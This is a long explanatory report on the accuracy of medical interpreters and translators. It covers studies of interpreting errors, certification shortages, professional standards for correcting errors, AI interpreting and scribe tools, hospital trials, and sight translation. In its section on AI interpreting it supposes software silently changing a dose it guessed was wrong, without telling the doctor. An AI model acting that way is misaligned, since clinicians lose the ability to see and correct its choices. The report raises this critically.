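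The study's evidence on serious errors is weaker. The paper describes the odds of a serious error as significantly lower for in-person professionals than for ad hoc interpreters, but its confidence interval includes no difference. Ad hoc interpreters still seem to have made more serious errors per visit, because they made so many more errors of every kind. The paper's figures work out to about five serious errors per visit for ad hoc interpreters and about one for professionals. But the ad hoc figure is based on only five visits, so a single visit with unusually many errors could have changed it.

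On average, the clinicians in these visits rated interpreting quality about the same for all three groups. Patients rated video interpreters highest, but they gave in-person professionals and ad hoc interpreters the same score, 3.4 out of 5, although the ad hoc interpreters made errors twice as often. A hospital that chooses interpreters based on feedback from clinicians and patients could easily keep inaccurate ones. I think this is the strongest argument for testing people before they start.

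### Limits of the evidence

All three studies involved Spanish, and none assigned interpreters at random. A relative might interpret because the visit was unplanned or the patient was sicker, which could also make the visit harder to interpret. Nápoles and colleagues adjusted for the complexity and length of the visit. They couldn't randomize because clinic staff considered it unethical to assign patients to an untrained interpreter, so a randomized trial that settles the question is unlikely.

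Evidence from other languages is limited. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, researchers recorded 20 emergency interviews in which relatives interpreted between Azeri and Persian. The relatives omitted and added more when interpreting from Azeri, their native language, into Persian than in the other direction. Those who lived with the patient added significantly more than those who didn't, perhaps because they knew the patient's history and filled it in. The study had no professional interpreters for comparison, so it can't show how much qualification would have helped.

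The studies also measured potential harm and did not follow patients to see whether anyone was hurt. In one visit that Nápoles and colleagues recorded, a doctor prescribed two extra-strength Tylenol every six hours and the interpreter said every four, which raises the daily total from 4 grams of acetaminophen to 6. The patient might have read the right interval on the bottle. Many errors must end harmlessly in this way, so there are surely far fewer injuries than potentially consequential errors.

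Some interpreting errors now outlast the conversation, though, because many clinicians use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and write the clinical note. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors and ran the recordings through two scribes. One scribe copied 11 of the errors into its notes and the other copied 12. Of the 10 errors made in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe copied 8 and the other copied all 10. Occasionally a scribe did better than the interpreter, as when one recorded wheezing that the interpreter had left out. The test was small and used scripted visits and 2025 software, but it shows how an interpreter's mistake could reach a doctor who wasn't in the room.

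### Errors by qualified people

Qualified people also make serious errors, and in some languages they make many. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison at Seattle Children's Hospital in which scorers graded translations without knowing who or what had produced them. They found at least one clinically impactful error in 4 of the 34 professional translations into Spanish, 11 into Somali, 13 into Vietnamese and 20 into Chinese.

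Twenty out of 34 is alarming for professional work. The count is high partly because the definition was broad enough to include errors that would only delay care. Some scorers may also have been strict, since a different pair of translators graded each language. Even so, a hospital shouldn't treat a professional's approval as proof that a translation is correct.

The scorers themselves sometimes couldn't tell whether an error mattered, and Martos and colleagues passed those cases to pediatricians.

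Interpreters can also lack subject knowledge without noticing it. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a study of dementia assessments, describes a Swedish clinician who asked a patient, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter rendered this in Arabic as a statement that the patient no longer cared about their looks, and the patient said no. The wording was close, but the question came from a standard questionnaire, and making it a statement changed what the patient was answering. An interpreter who didn't know how such questionnaires work would have had no reason to keep it as a question.

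A more recent study, *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026), shows how much accuracy can depend on the individual interpreter. Interpreters of six languages interpreted the same 14 recorded passages from doctors' visits. They had completed a recognized four-week course, but none held national certification from NBCMI. Four of their 84 versions were clinically wrong, compared with 28 of the app's. Three of those four came from the Amharic interpreter, who did hardly better than the app, which got four passages clinically wrong in Amharic.

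The researchers warn against generalizing these results from the particular interpreters to everyone who speaks the language. They also assessed the passages by having other people translate them back into English, which could have introduced some of the errors. But if a hospital's only Amharic interpreter performed like this, having that person check the software would help little, and the hospital wouldn't discover the interpreter's errors without a second Amharic speaker.

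### Languages with few or no certified people

At the end of 2024, NBCMI had 2,292 active certified interpreters in Spanish, 112 in Russian, 100 in Mandarin, 92 in Korean, 90 in Cantonese and 33 in Vietnamese. Candidates passed only 2 of the 23 Vietnamese oral exams that year. CCHI certifies people separately, so these aren't national totals. Neither organization has a bilingual exam for Somali, Haitian Creole or Amharic.

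Certified translators are scarce too. Kent State University's *Learning About the American Translators Association* reports that fewer than 2,000 of the association's more than 10,000 members are certified, across all languages and subjects. The association currently certifies translation from English into 16 languages, including Spanish and Chinese but not Vietnamese or Somali, the other languages in the Seattle study. It certifies Arabic translation only into English, whereas discharge instructions need to be translated from English into Arabic.

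The regulation allows hospitals to use remote interpreters, and the video interpreters in the Nápoles study were about as accurate as those in the room. Remote work suits written review even better, because a translator can read a document anywhere and at any hour. Remote work doesn't help if every translator of the language is busy. Martos and colleagues also report that professional translation commonly takes several days.

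For some Indigenous languages, hospitals use relay interpreting, in which one interpreter translates the patient's language into a language such as Spanish and a second translates that into English. Each step adds errors. If each interpreter gets 95% of sentences right and their errors are independent, about 90% of sentences will be right after both steps. The second interpreter can't correct the first without knowing the patient's language.

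Where no certification exam exists, a hospital can buy a language test. Tennessee Language Center's *ALTA Language Proficiency Testing* advertises separate tests of speaking and writing in more than 80 languages, at $105 each, with results in two business days. This is much better than taking an employee's word for their language skills. But candidates taking the writing test only write responses to prompts in the target language, so the test can show that someone writes good Somali, but not that they would notice a sentence missing from a Somali translation.

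A hospital can test for that itself by planting errors in a translation it already trusts and counting how many the candidate finds. Even someone who reads no Somali can change a 6 to a 4 or delete a line. Only a Somali speaker can write subtler errors, but wrong numbers and missing lines are among the errors that hurt people.

Otherwise hospitals turn to whoever is available. The law permits this in the emergencies described earlier. It also lets a patient choose an accompanying adult as interpreter if the patient asks in private, a qualified interpreter is there to confirm the request, and the arrangement is appropriate. These conditions protect patients from pressure by relatives, but they require a qualified interpreter, whom the hospital may be unable to find.

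Because of the shortage, the loose wording of "demonstrated proficiency" is probably the right choice. If HHS required ATA certification, no hospital could lawfully use machine translation for a Somali discharge instruction, however good the software became. The current wording lets a hospital test a Somali speaker's proficiency and have them check the translation. The drawback is that "reviewed by a qualified translator" can mean a check by a certified Spanish translator or by someone who recently passed a general writing test. When the reviewer has only passed such a test, hospitals would do well to rely more on standard texts that several people have reviewed, and to have an interpreter go through the instructions with the patient.

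### Questions about a proposed checker

- **Tested skill in both languages:** Which exam did this person pass, in which direction, and did it test writing or only speech?
- **Subject knowledge:** Can they tell which errors would matter for this patient, and which clinician can they ask when they can't?
- **Independence:** Did they produce the translation themselves, or do they know the patient? HHS advises hospitals to find a different interpreter if the two know each other.
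- **Time:** Can they read the whole source and the whole translation before the patient has to act on it?

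## Catching and correcting errors during live interpreting

In most exam rooms, an interpreter has to check her own words because nobody else present knows both languages. She therefore lacks the independence that a hospital would want in someone reviewing a written translation. To compensate, the profession has developed habits that make an interpreter's errors easier to notice while people are still talking.

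Two American documents describe these habits. *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), contains 32 standards with an example of each. The California Healthcare Interpreting Association (CHIA) published its own standards in 2002, including a protocol for what to do before, during and after a visit.

### How an interpreted visit should go

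Under CHIA's protocol, the interpreter first gives her name and the language, and promises confidentiality. She tells the doctor and the patient that she will interpret everything they say and may have to interrupt to clarify something, and she asks them to talk to each other rather than to her and to pause often. Then she asks whether the doctor wants to tell her anything in advance. The warning about interruptions makes the doctor less likely to mistake one for incompetence. If the doctor tells her that the visit is about starting a new drug, she will know to listen for the dose.

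Once the visit begins, the interpreter interprets everything said, even if it seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. When a doctor gives a dose in milligrams and then in tablets, everyone has a second chance to catch a wrong number, and an interpreter who drops the second version removes that chance. NCIHC also expects her to keep the speaker's level of language. She doesn't replace a doctor's technical term with a simpler explanation unless the other language has no equivalent, but she may ask the doctor to rephrase it, so that the doctor knows what the patient has heard.

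The interpreter controls the pace by asking people to slow down, pause or speak one at a time. CHIA recommends two interpreters for anything longer than 45 minutes, and a break of 10 to 15 minutes after an hour of continuous work. NCIHC expects an interpreter on a long assignment to tell the others when she is getting too tired to be accurate.

Interpreters normally speak in the first person. When a patient says in Spanish that her chest hurts, Pilar says "My chest hurts", which keeps the doctor and patient talking to each other. But "I didn't understand" could come from the patient or from Pilar, so both organizations require Pilar to announce when she is speaking for herself, with a phrase such as "The interpreter would like to ask". The doctor and the patient each need to hear this in their own language, so that the patient isn't left watching two professionals talk about her in English.

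If Pilar doesn't understand something, she asks before she interprets it. CHIA also wants her to look for signs that the doctor or the patient is confused, but she should preferably wait for one of them to ask for help unless communication is seriously impaired.

When an interpreter notices her own error, she corrects it as soon as possible. CHIA tells interpreters to reveal the error as well. If she has given a wrong number and simply uses the right one later, the patient has heard two numbers and can't tell which to follow. Announcing a mistake in front of a doctor is unpleasant, and an interpreter who worries about her reputation has a reason to skip it. NCIHC's standards also rule out blaming others for her interpreting errors.

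Finally, an interpreter has to recognize when an assignment is beyond her skill. NCIHC requires interpreters to disclose the limits of their skill, and CHIA tells them to consider declining assignments that exceed it. This is probably the weakest safeguard, because an interpreter who doesn't know she lacks the skill won't withdraw.

The standards rest on professional agreement. NCIHC reviewed existing standards, held seven focus groups, and then surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people, more than 90% of whom approved almost every standard. The standards are therefore a good guide to what experienced people consider sound practice, but the survey didn't measure how many errors each habit catches. Neither did the studies of recorded visits, which compared groups of interpreters rather than habits.

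### "Fifteen" heard as "fifty"

An invented example shows how the habits work together. A doctor is prescribing prednisone, a steroid, for polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that causes pain and stiffness in the shoulders and hips. The doctor says, "Take fifteen milligrams every morning." A cart rattles past and Pilar, the interpreter, hears "fifty", so she tells the patient in Spanish to take *cincuenta miligramos*. Doctors do prescribe 50 milligrams of prednisone for some other conditions, so the dose doesn't seem absurd to her.

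The doctor continues, "That's three of the five-milligram tablets." Pilar interprets this correctly and then realizes that three times five is fifteen. She says in English that the interpreter may have misheard the dose, and asks whether it was "one five" or "five zero". The doctor says it was one five. Pilar tells the patient in Spanish that the interpreter made a mistake, that the dose is *quince*, not *cincuenta*, and that this means three tablets. Then she tells the doctor she has corrected it.

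Pilar caught this error at the third of five opportunities.

| Moment | Who could catch it | How | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor says the dose | Pilar | She is unsure of the number and asks | She is sure that she heard "fifty" |
| Pilar says *cincuenta* | The doctor | The doctor recognizes the Spanish number | The doctor knows no Spanish |
| The doctor mentions three tablets | Pilar or the patient | Three 5 mg tablets don't make 50 mg | Neither of them does the arithmetic |
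| The patient repeats the instruction | The doctor | Pilar says "fifty" in English | The doctor expects "fifteen" and hears it |
| The patient collects the drug | The patient or the pharmacist | The label gives the dose as 15 mg | The patient can't read the label, and the pharmacist doesn't know what Pilar said |

The fourth row is the least obvious. Asking the patient to repeat the instruction is a good check, but here Pilar has to interpret the answer back into English, where the same two words can be confused again. She says "fifty", and the doctor may hear "fifteen" because that is the number the doctor expects. Giving the digits separately, as "one five", avoids the problem in both directions. The patient can't tell from the Spanish that the numbers were confused, because *quince* and *cincuenta* sound nothing alike.

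Most of these opportunities depend on something the doctor does. If the doctor had never mentioned tablets, Pilar would have had no reason to doubt what she heard.

Now suppose that Pilar heard correctly and the doctor said "fifty" by mistake. She interprets it accurately, then hears about the three tablets and notices the same contradiction. She can't change the number to fifteen, because that would be a substitution, and the mistake might be in the number of tablets. Whether she should mention the contradiction depends on the interpreter's role.

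### Conduit, clarifier or advocate

In the conduit model, the interpreter converts each message into the other language and otherwise stays out of the conversation. CHIA traces this model to court interpreting, where the ideal interpreter disappears and leaves only a voice. CHIA considers the model mistaken and describes four roles instead, in order of increasing difficulty and controversy:

- A message converter renders everything and manages whose turn it is to speak.
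- A message clarifier points out a confusing word and has the speaker explain it.
- A cultural clarifier points out a difference in custom or belief that may be causing a misunderstanding. NCIHC gives the example of a fasting patient whose doctor tells them to take a medicine by mouth.
- A patient advocate acts on the patient's behalf, for instance by explaining how to file a complaint.

The main argument for staying close to the conduit role is that interpreters are not clinicians. If Pilar explains a side effect herself, she may make a mistake that the doctor can't catch because she is speaking Spanish. Untrained interpreters often go wrong in this way by answering questions the doctor meant for the patient. CHIA warns that when an interpreter advocates for a patient, staff may resent the interpreter and treat the patient worse. It also warns that an interpreter who acts without consulting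 the patient takes over a decision that belonged to the patient.

Words and concepts don't match neatly between languages, so somebody has to deal with the gaps. The interpreter may also be the only person who can see that something is going wrong. CHIA quotes the interpreter Kontrimas, who argued in 2000 that it is reasonable to alert someone who can fix a problem rather than "sit back and watch a disaster unfold". NCIHC's standards allow an interpreter to speak out when others have overlooked a life-threatening allergy, but forbid her to advise patients on health care questions. These rules are compatible because telling the doctor about an allergy is different from telling the patient which drug to take.

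The two sides disagree less about the prednisone case than you would expect from their labels. If Pilar tells everyone that three five-milligram tablets make fifteen milligrams and asks the doctor which number is right, the doctor still decides on the dose. A strict conduit would interpret both numbers and leave the patient to make sense of them. It's hard to see whose authority that would protect, since any doctor would want to know about the discrepancy.

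CHIA discusses a harder case, in which a patient tells the interpreter something and adds that the doctor mustn't know. Interpreters can often prevent this by warning people not to say anything they don't want interpreted. If it happens anyway, CHIA usually starts from confidentiality, but the interpreter has to consider whether the information is critical to the patient's safety, which she may not have the medical knowledge to judge. An English-speaking patient can withhold information from a doctor, and CHIA asks why someone who needs an interpreter shouldn't have the same right. NCIHC's principle is confidentiality "within the treating team", which makes it easier to justify telling the doctor. CHIA offers a six-step procedure for thinking through such conflicts and lets each interpreter decide whether to act as an advocate.

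### Training interpreters to raise safety concerns

An interpreter who has permission to speak up may still keep quiet. She often ranks low in the room, may work for an outside agency, and has to interrupt someone who isn't used to being interrupted. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, addressed this problem in TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork training program it developed with the Department of Defense. In 2012 AHRQ added a module on patients with limited English, which treats the interpreter as a member of the care team and teaches clinicians and interpreters the same methods.

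The module includes a short briefing before the visit, much like CHIA's. It also teaches the "check-back", in which the listener repeats a message and the speaker confirms or corrects it. If Pilar had first asked "Fifty, five zero?", the doctor would have corrected her before the patient heard any number.

The module teaches three phrases for raising a concern, abbreviated CUS: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue". A speaker who gets no response moves to the next phrase, and the last one means the team should stop and sort out the problem. Pilar could say, "The interpreter is concerned that the two doses don't match." She would be reporting a problem without claiming to know the answer, which also addresses much of the conduit side's objection.

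Fixed phrases spare people from having to find polite wording under pressure, but they work best when the doctor has taken the same training and recognizes them as a signal. A telephone interpreter may work with many clinicians at several hospitals in a day, and most of those clinicians may never have heard of CUS. TeamSTEPPS therefore helps most where a hospital has its own interpreters and trains them alongside the rest of the staff.

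### The same steps with AI interpreting

NCIHC's *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting* (July 2024) turns many of the rules for human interpreters into questions for companies that sell AI interpreting. The questions cover how a product monitors its own output, clarifies misunderstandings openly, detects that a listener doesn't understand, and intervenes when a patient is in immediate danger. The answers vary between products, so the last column of this table lists what a product would need to do the same job.

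| Step | Human interpreter | What an AI product would need |
|---|---|---|
| Opening briefing | Explains the rules and asks about the visit | A spoken introduction in both languages, and a way to enter the purpose of the visit |
| Doubt about a word | Says that she didn't hear it clearly | A measure of confidence that users can see or hear |
| Repetition | Asks the speaker before interpreting | A prompt to the speaker in place of a best guess |
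| Its own error | Announces it and corrects it | A spoken correction, because the listener may not notice a change on a screen |
| A confused listener | Watches faces and listens for hesitation | A camera, or a way to react to what people say |
| Work beyond its ability | Declines or withdraws | A point at which it stops and connects a human |
| Danger to the patient | May speak up | A decision by its designers about when to interrupt |

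Suppose the prednisone visit used software that transcribes speech and then translates the transcript. The cart rattles past, and the software transcribes "fifteen" as "50". The patient hears *cincuenta*, a faithful translation of the wrong number. If the product displays its English transcript, the doctor can see "50 mg" on the screen. This is an advantage over a human interpreter, because the doctor can't see what Pilar heard. But the doctor has to look at the screen, and the English transcript won't show a mistake in translating a correct number.

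Software that uses the whole conversation as context could also detect that 50 milligrams doesn't fit with three tablets. It could then ask the doctor, as Pilar did, or it could output *quince* because fifteen fits the context better. If it output *quince*, the patient would get the right dose, but the doctor would never learn that the software had chosen it. If the doctor had meant 50 milligrams and miscounted the tablets, the software would have silently changed a correct dose to a wrong one. By the standards for human interpreters, a silent choice is a substitution even when the guess is right.

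Current language models can ask for clarification, and ordinary chatbots often do. Whether an interpreting product does so reliably depends on its design, and a company that advertises fast, smooth conversation has a reason to keep interruptions rare. A human interpreter might hesitate when guessing, but a synthetic voice sounds equally confident whether the system is guessing or translating a clear sentence.

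NCIHC also lists questions for the hospital. Can the patient and the clinician accept or refuse AI each time, and choose a qualified interpreter instead? How will staff switch to a human in the middle of a conversation? How will the hospital track errors? Switching to a human is the AI equivalent of an interpreter withdrawing when they aren't competent to continue. If the software can't tell when it is failing, the clinician or the patient must decide when to switch, and neither can compare what was said with its interpretation.

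Parts of the guidance are out of date, such as the assumption that AI can't sight-translate a document. Current models can read a photographed page and speak its content in another language. The questions about conduct are less dated, because they concern what a product does after an error, and better models still make errors.

This comparison may be unfair to AI, because it sets software against an interpreter who follows every standard. At night, the alternative may be a relative of the patient, who doesn't announce corrections either. That is a good reason to use AI when no qualified interpreter can be reached, but a much weaker one when an interpreter is available by telephone within a few minutes.

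### Telling patients, and choosing which conversations are suitable

NCIHC drew on guidance from the Stakeholders Advocating for Fair and Ethical AI in Interpreting (SAFE-AI) Task Force (2024), which people in the language industry founded in 2023. The task force released the guidance on June 26, 2024, after a year of surveys, two studies and consultation. The task force's partner, the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET, 2024), lists principles for automated interpreting that include users' autonomy, safety and wellbeing, public information about the AI's quality, and companies' accountability for errors and harm.

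Patients can't ask for a human interpreter if they don't know they are listening to a machine. In a position statement, the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT, 2025) holds that interpreting and translation providers who use AI tools must tell clients or end users, so that they can decide whether to accept the use of AI. AUSIT also points out that facial expressions carry meaning in sign languages but may be missing from the data used to build AI systems. Software trained on such data could render the hand movements correctly and still miss part of the message.

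The SAFE AI Task Force (2025) and CoSET released Part A of an evaluation toolkit on August 27, 2025, the first of three planned parts. The toolkit is for people who buy and manage language services, such as compliance officers and directors of language access. It helps them decide when to use AI, when to combine it with human interpreters, and when to reserve a conversation for a qualified interpreter. Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* describes the toolkit's intended users as early adopters. MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting* reports that the two groups have also proposed a risk framework for automated interpreting.

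Sorting conversations by risk is sensible, but the risk can change during a conversation. A nurse who asks what a patient would like for lunch may learn that the patient has chest pain. A hospital that allows AI for simple exchanges therefore needs a rule for when to stop using it, and a human interpreter who can join quickly.

### Trials and deployments in 2025 and 2026

The clearest measurements still come from Feinberg and colleagues, whose interpreters did much better than a voice app on recorded passages. Interpreters can't ask a recording for clarification, so this kind of test measures how well people and software render a message they hear, but not the clarifying and correcting that the standards of conduct require. It may therefore understate how well a good interpreter does in a real visit. It also can't show whether software would have asked about an unclear dose.

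Trials in hospitals could fill this gap, but so far most public information about them consists of plans and announcements. Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, reported in June that Monash Health, one of Australia's largest health services, was testing a real-time translation tool that it is developing with the company Heidi. The trial starts with 10 languages and takes place during real interactions, including consultations and inpatient care. Professional interpreters remain available, especially for complex or sensitive conversations. At Monash, 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, so the tool could be used often.

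The announcement includes no results, error threshold or comparison group. Heidi and Monash are evaluating a product they are developing together, and Heidi has a commercial interest in the outcome. An independent count of errors would be more convincing than the partners' own evaluation.

*St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (Mc Donagh, 2026) reports that the Dublin hospital made those bookings in 2025, about 26 a day, and that most lasted less than an hour. About 70% were for Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese or Polish. In July 2026 the hospital was asking companies to quote for technology that staff could use immediately in urgent situations, and in short appointments with quick questions about a patient's medical history. The technology had to translate well in a medical context, be easy to use, and comply with European data protection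 law.

Quick questions can still be risky. A wrong answer to "Are you allergic to penicillin?" could kill the patient. The range of languages is another difficulty. Mc Donagh reports that Tallaght University Hospital needed interpreters for 64 languages over 17 months, so good results in the five most common languages at St. James's would leave many patients' languages untested.

By December 3, 2026, an Irish Times opinion column, *Lost in translation* (Emerson, 2026), was presenting AI translation in an emergency department, probably at St. James's, as good news. Emerson argues that if AI can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. That is plausible for noise and time pressure, which are worse there than almost anywhere, but less plausible for a long conversation about a terminal diagnosis, where the hard parts are tone and noticing what the patient hasn't understood.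 A columnist's favorable judgment is also much weaker evidence than a count of errors and corrections.

An earlier pilot in Northern Ireland used a handheld translation device in two emergency departments and in general practices. The device could translate up to 108 languages as audio or text, according to Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024). The Trust said the device was helping communication, but it also ran the pilot.

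A useful trial would count both the errors made during a visit and the errors left uncorrected when the patient leaves. Suppose that software makes 10 errors in a visit and corrects none, while an interpreter makes 15 and corrects 60% of them. The software makes fewer errors, but it leaves 10 uncorrected and the interpreter leaves 6. If the software corrected half of its errors, it would leave only 5. These numbers are assumptions, and a trial would have to measure the real ones.

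Hospitals can get a first estimate of how well interpreting software handles errors without putting patients at risk. Staff and bilingual actors can stage a visit in which the doctor mumbles a dose, contradicts it a minute later and talks over the patient, who then asks for a human interpreter. Bilingual reviewers can check the recording for whether the software prompted the doctor to clarify the dose, announced its corrections and handed over when the patient asked. Hospitals could also test human interpreters with the same script and compare the results directly.

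## Reading a written document aloud in the patient's language

Many visits end with the clinician handing the interpreter a page of English and asking her to read it aloud in the patient's language. This task, called sight translation, requires her to translate a written text in the short time an interpreter has. NCIHC published guidelines on it in March 2010, according to its *Publications*. The Australian institute AUSIT advises the clinicians, lawyers and police officers who hand over the documents in its *Guidelines for People Who Work with Interpreters*.

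### From preview to questions

The interpreter first reads the document silently. AUSIT says she should have time to skim it for meaning, look up difficult terms, ask the clinician about anything unclear and plan how to divide long sentences. In a training video from EthnoMed (2016), a website about health care across cultures, the interpreter studies a one-page handout before reading it aloud. An interpreter who skips this step is likely to stumble or stop halfway through a sentence. The preview also lets her decide whether to read the document aloud at all.

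She then translates the page aloud, sentence by sentence. Suppose Pilar's page says, "Stop taking your blood thinner five days before the procedure unless your cardiologist has told you to continue, and do not eat after midnight." AUSIT lets her split this into shorter sentences but not simplify it. If she drops the part about the cardiologist because the sentence is long, a patient with an artificial heart valve might stop taking the drug that prevents clots.

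The patient asks what to do if he took the drug this morning. Pilar interprets his question for the doctor and the doctor's answer for him. As in any visit, she doesn't give medical advice. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, part of a draft revision of its code of ethics, applies this rule even to interpreters who have relevant medical knowledge.

This is why the doctor has to stay in the room. NCIHC, AUSIT and EthnoMed all require it. AUSIT also quotes a guide for Australian clinicians that lets a colleague stay instead, even a non-clinical one. That rule is too loose for Pilar's patient, because a receptionist can't tell him what to do about the blood thinner.

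A telephone interpreter can't see the document, so AUSIT recommends sending it to her in advance. Otherwise, the clinician reads it aloud one sentence at a time, and she interprets it as she would any other speech.

### Which documents are suitable

AUSIT considers 200 to 300 words ideal and excludes complex or technical documents of any length. EthnoMed considers one to two pages generally appropriate, depending on the topic and the density of the text. A full single-spaced page holds roughly 500 words, so an interpreter following EthnoMed might accept a document three times as long as AUSIT's ideal. *Sight translation in Public Service Interpreting* (Vargas-Urpi, 2018) quotes passages from NCIHC's 2010 guidelines that sort documents by kind, treating specific instructions as suitable and legal documents as unsuitable.

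In *Translation*, a webinar for interpreter trainers, Langan (2016) adds everyday examples, including health history forms and medicine bottle labels.

| Document | Read it aloud? | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine label | Yes | |
| One page of instructions for this patient | Yes, after a preview | |
| Short letter the patient has brought | Usually, into English | |
| Long pamphlet about a disease | No | Order a written translation, and have the clinician explain the main points |
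| Information about joining a clinical trial | No | Order a written translation |
| Consent form for surgery | No | Use a written translation, with the clinician there to explain it |

A word count is easy to apply but measures difficulty badly. Langan counts the ideas in a sentence instead. "The cat ran" has one, while "The big man saw a black cat running" has five. Written language usually has more ideas per sentence than speech, so 200 words of a formal notice can be harder to translate aloud than 300 words of advice about a bandage.

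NCIHC's training standards of 2011 use a vaguer limit. *Written Translation at Healthcare Interpreting Appointments* (Eby, Peña and Weil, 2019) quotes them as calling for basic skill in on-the-spot translation of "simple oral and written instructions". The standards expect the interpreter to decide when this is appropriate, but people can easily disagree about what is simple. An insulin instruction might read, "If your sugar is over 200, take 2 extra units. If it is over 250, take 4." The vocabulary is simple, but a listener has to remember four numbers and match them correctly. A doctor who writes such instructions every day would probably still call the whole page simple. If nobody has defined "simple", the person with more authority is likely to settle the disagreement, and that is rarely the interpreter. A hospital could avoid this by setting its own limits on the number of words and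 of doses or conditions per page.

### Consent forms

None of the three sources favors having an interpreter sight translate a complex consent form, but they recommend different alternatives. NCIHC, as quoted by Vargas-Urpi, advises having a professional translate the form in writing. The interpreter can then read the translation aloud if necessary, with the clinician present to answer questions and say which text the interpreter may omit. NCIHC's reason is that medical interpreters often don't know legal terms and may mistranslate them.

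AUSIT describes a method that works without a translation. The clinician summarizes the procedure and its risks, and the interpreter interprets the summary. Ideally the patient also gets a written translation, although the signed English form remains the legal document. With this method, the patient may sign something the clinician didn't mention, such as permission for students to take part in the operation. NCIHC's method avoids that problem, but only if the hospital has a translation in the patient's language.

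In an EthnoMed video, a physician asks an interpreter to sight translate a consent form and tries to leave while she explains why she won't. Had she agreed, she would have been alone with the patient and effectively obtaining consent for an invasive procedure, which is the physician's responsibility.

Practice has been less strict than the guidelines. The guide that Alvarado-Little and colleagues wrote for NCIHC and the American Translators Association came out in April 2010, a month after the guidelines, yet it treats Pilar's sight translation of the bypass consent form as routine. Nadya reads her own written translation aloud, which is closer to what NCIHC recommends.

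### How well it works

Vargas-Urpi watched five women sight translate the same document in a simulation. An official in Catalonia gave each of them a 126-word Spanish list of the papers that a Chinese mother needed to enroll her son in school. All five started translating immediately, without reading the list through or asking the official anything.

The first item was the "family book", a booklet that Spain issues to parents when they register their first child's birth. The boy was born in China, so his mother wouldn't have one, but according to the last sentence of the list, his passport would do instead. Two of the women left that sentence out, and one of them told the mother to bring a birth certificate. A third kept the list and explained it after the official left. Only one of the women regularly passed the mother's questions on to the official.

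These women had experience but no specific training in this kind of interpreting, and four of them described themselves as intercultural mediators, whose job in Catalonia includes giving advice. The results therefore don't show how often a trained medical interpreter would omit something. Still, a short text and an official in the room weren't enough to prevent omissions. The list was less than half of AUSIT's maximum length, and the women would have seen the sentence about the passport if they had read to the end first.

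The women also pointed to each line as they translated it and paused to look for a nod before going on, both of which Vargas-Urpi recommends teaching.

There is little other evidence. Vargas-Urpi found few studies of sight translation in real conversations between a professional and a member of the public. She cites a 2004 comparison of six professional interpreters, but it comes from research on conference interpreting. Researchers have counted errors in interpreted medical visits since at least 2003, but there seems to be no comparable error rate for sight translation in health care.

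Evidence on what patients remember is also indirect. *Prohibiting Babel*, a study of information given before anesthesia, compared people who had lay interpreters, people who had professional interpreters, and German speakers. Those with lay interpreters recalled few of the facts. This suggests that the choice of interpreter affects recall, but the study didn't test whether patients remember less from a page read aloud than from one they can read themselves.

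### What the patient takes home

At home, the patient has only a memory of what the interpreter said, and nobody can review it. If they forget whether to stop the blood thinner two or five days before the procedure, they can't look it up.

The task also divides the interpreter's attention, because she reads the next phrase while saying the current one. AUSIT warns that this takes exceptional focus. It is easier than interpreting a conversation in one respect, since she can look back at a number instead of relying on memory. But she can't listen to herself as carefully while reading ahead, so she may not notice that she has skipped a line.

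A recording solves part of the problem, because the patient can listen again at home and, if the hospital keeps a copy, another interpreter can compare it with the English. Eby and colleagues report that in 2015, a language services coordinator at Johns Hopkins Hospital described sending patients home with a card that plays the interpreter's version of the doctor's instructions at the push of a button.

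Some interpreters write a translation instead. One told CCHI that she does this for patient-specific instructions if they are under a page long and she has time during the appointment. She types the translation below the clinician's English in the medical record, reads it back to the clinician in English, and then reads it to the patient in their language. She adds her own name and the clinician's.

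Reading the text back lets the clinician catch a dose that the interpreter misunderstood, but it works less well for typing errors. An interpreter who meant to type 15 but typed 50 may see the number she intended and read out "fifteen". A second person would be more likely to read the number as typed.

### Checking an AI-translated handout at the bedside

An interpreter can also help when software has already translated the page. Jue, an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, asked the hospital's translators to work on phrases that Google Translate and large language models had translated, without showing them the original English (Jue, 2026). Google Translate and ChatGPT had produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. The experiment was small and newer models may do better, but invented words are a serious fault in a discharge instruction.

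Jue recommends sending written discharge instructions to professional medical translators or reviewing them with a qualified telephone or video interpreter in front of the patient. In the second option, the interpreter might only interpret the doctor's explanation of the English instructions. The patient then hears the right information, but nobody has checked the translated handout. To check it, the interpreter has to compare it with the English source sentence by sentence and tell the doctor about any difference.

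A video interpreter can do this if the hospital sends her both versions. On the telephone, the doctor could read each English sentence aloud and the patient could read out the matching sentence from the handout, so that the interpreter hears both. This is slow and works only if the patient can read.

| Problem in the handout | Would a bedside comparison find it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong dose, date or side of the body | Probably, if she checks every number and detail |
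| Missing or added sentence | Probably, if she has both versions |
| Invented word | Yes, unless she takes it for a medical term she doesn't know |
| Correct wording that this patient doesn't understand | Often, because the patient is there to ask |
| Plausible but wrong medical term | Only if she knows the right one |
| Wrong instruction in the English source | Only if the doctor notices it |
| Misspelling that changes the meaning | Perhaps not, especially if she only hears the text |

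The fourth and sixth rows show the advantages of translating at the bedside rather than at a desk. The patient can point out a confusing sentence, and the doctor hears their own instructions again while there is still time to change them.

When reading a handout aloud reveals an error, someone has to correct both the patient's page and the hospital's copy before the patient leaves. If the interpreter only says "four tablets, not six," the handout the patient takes home will still have the wrong number.

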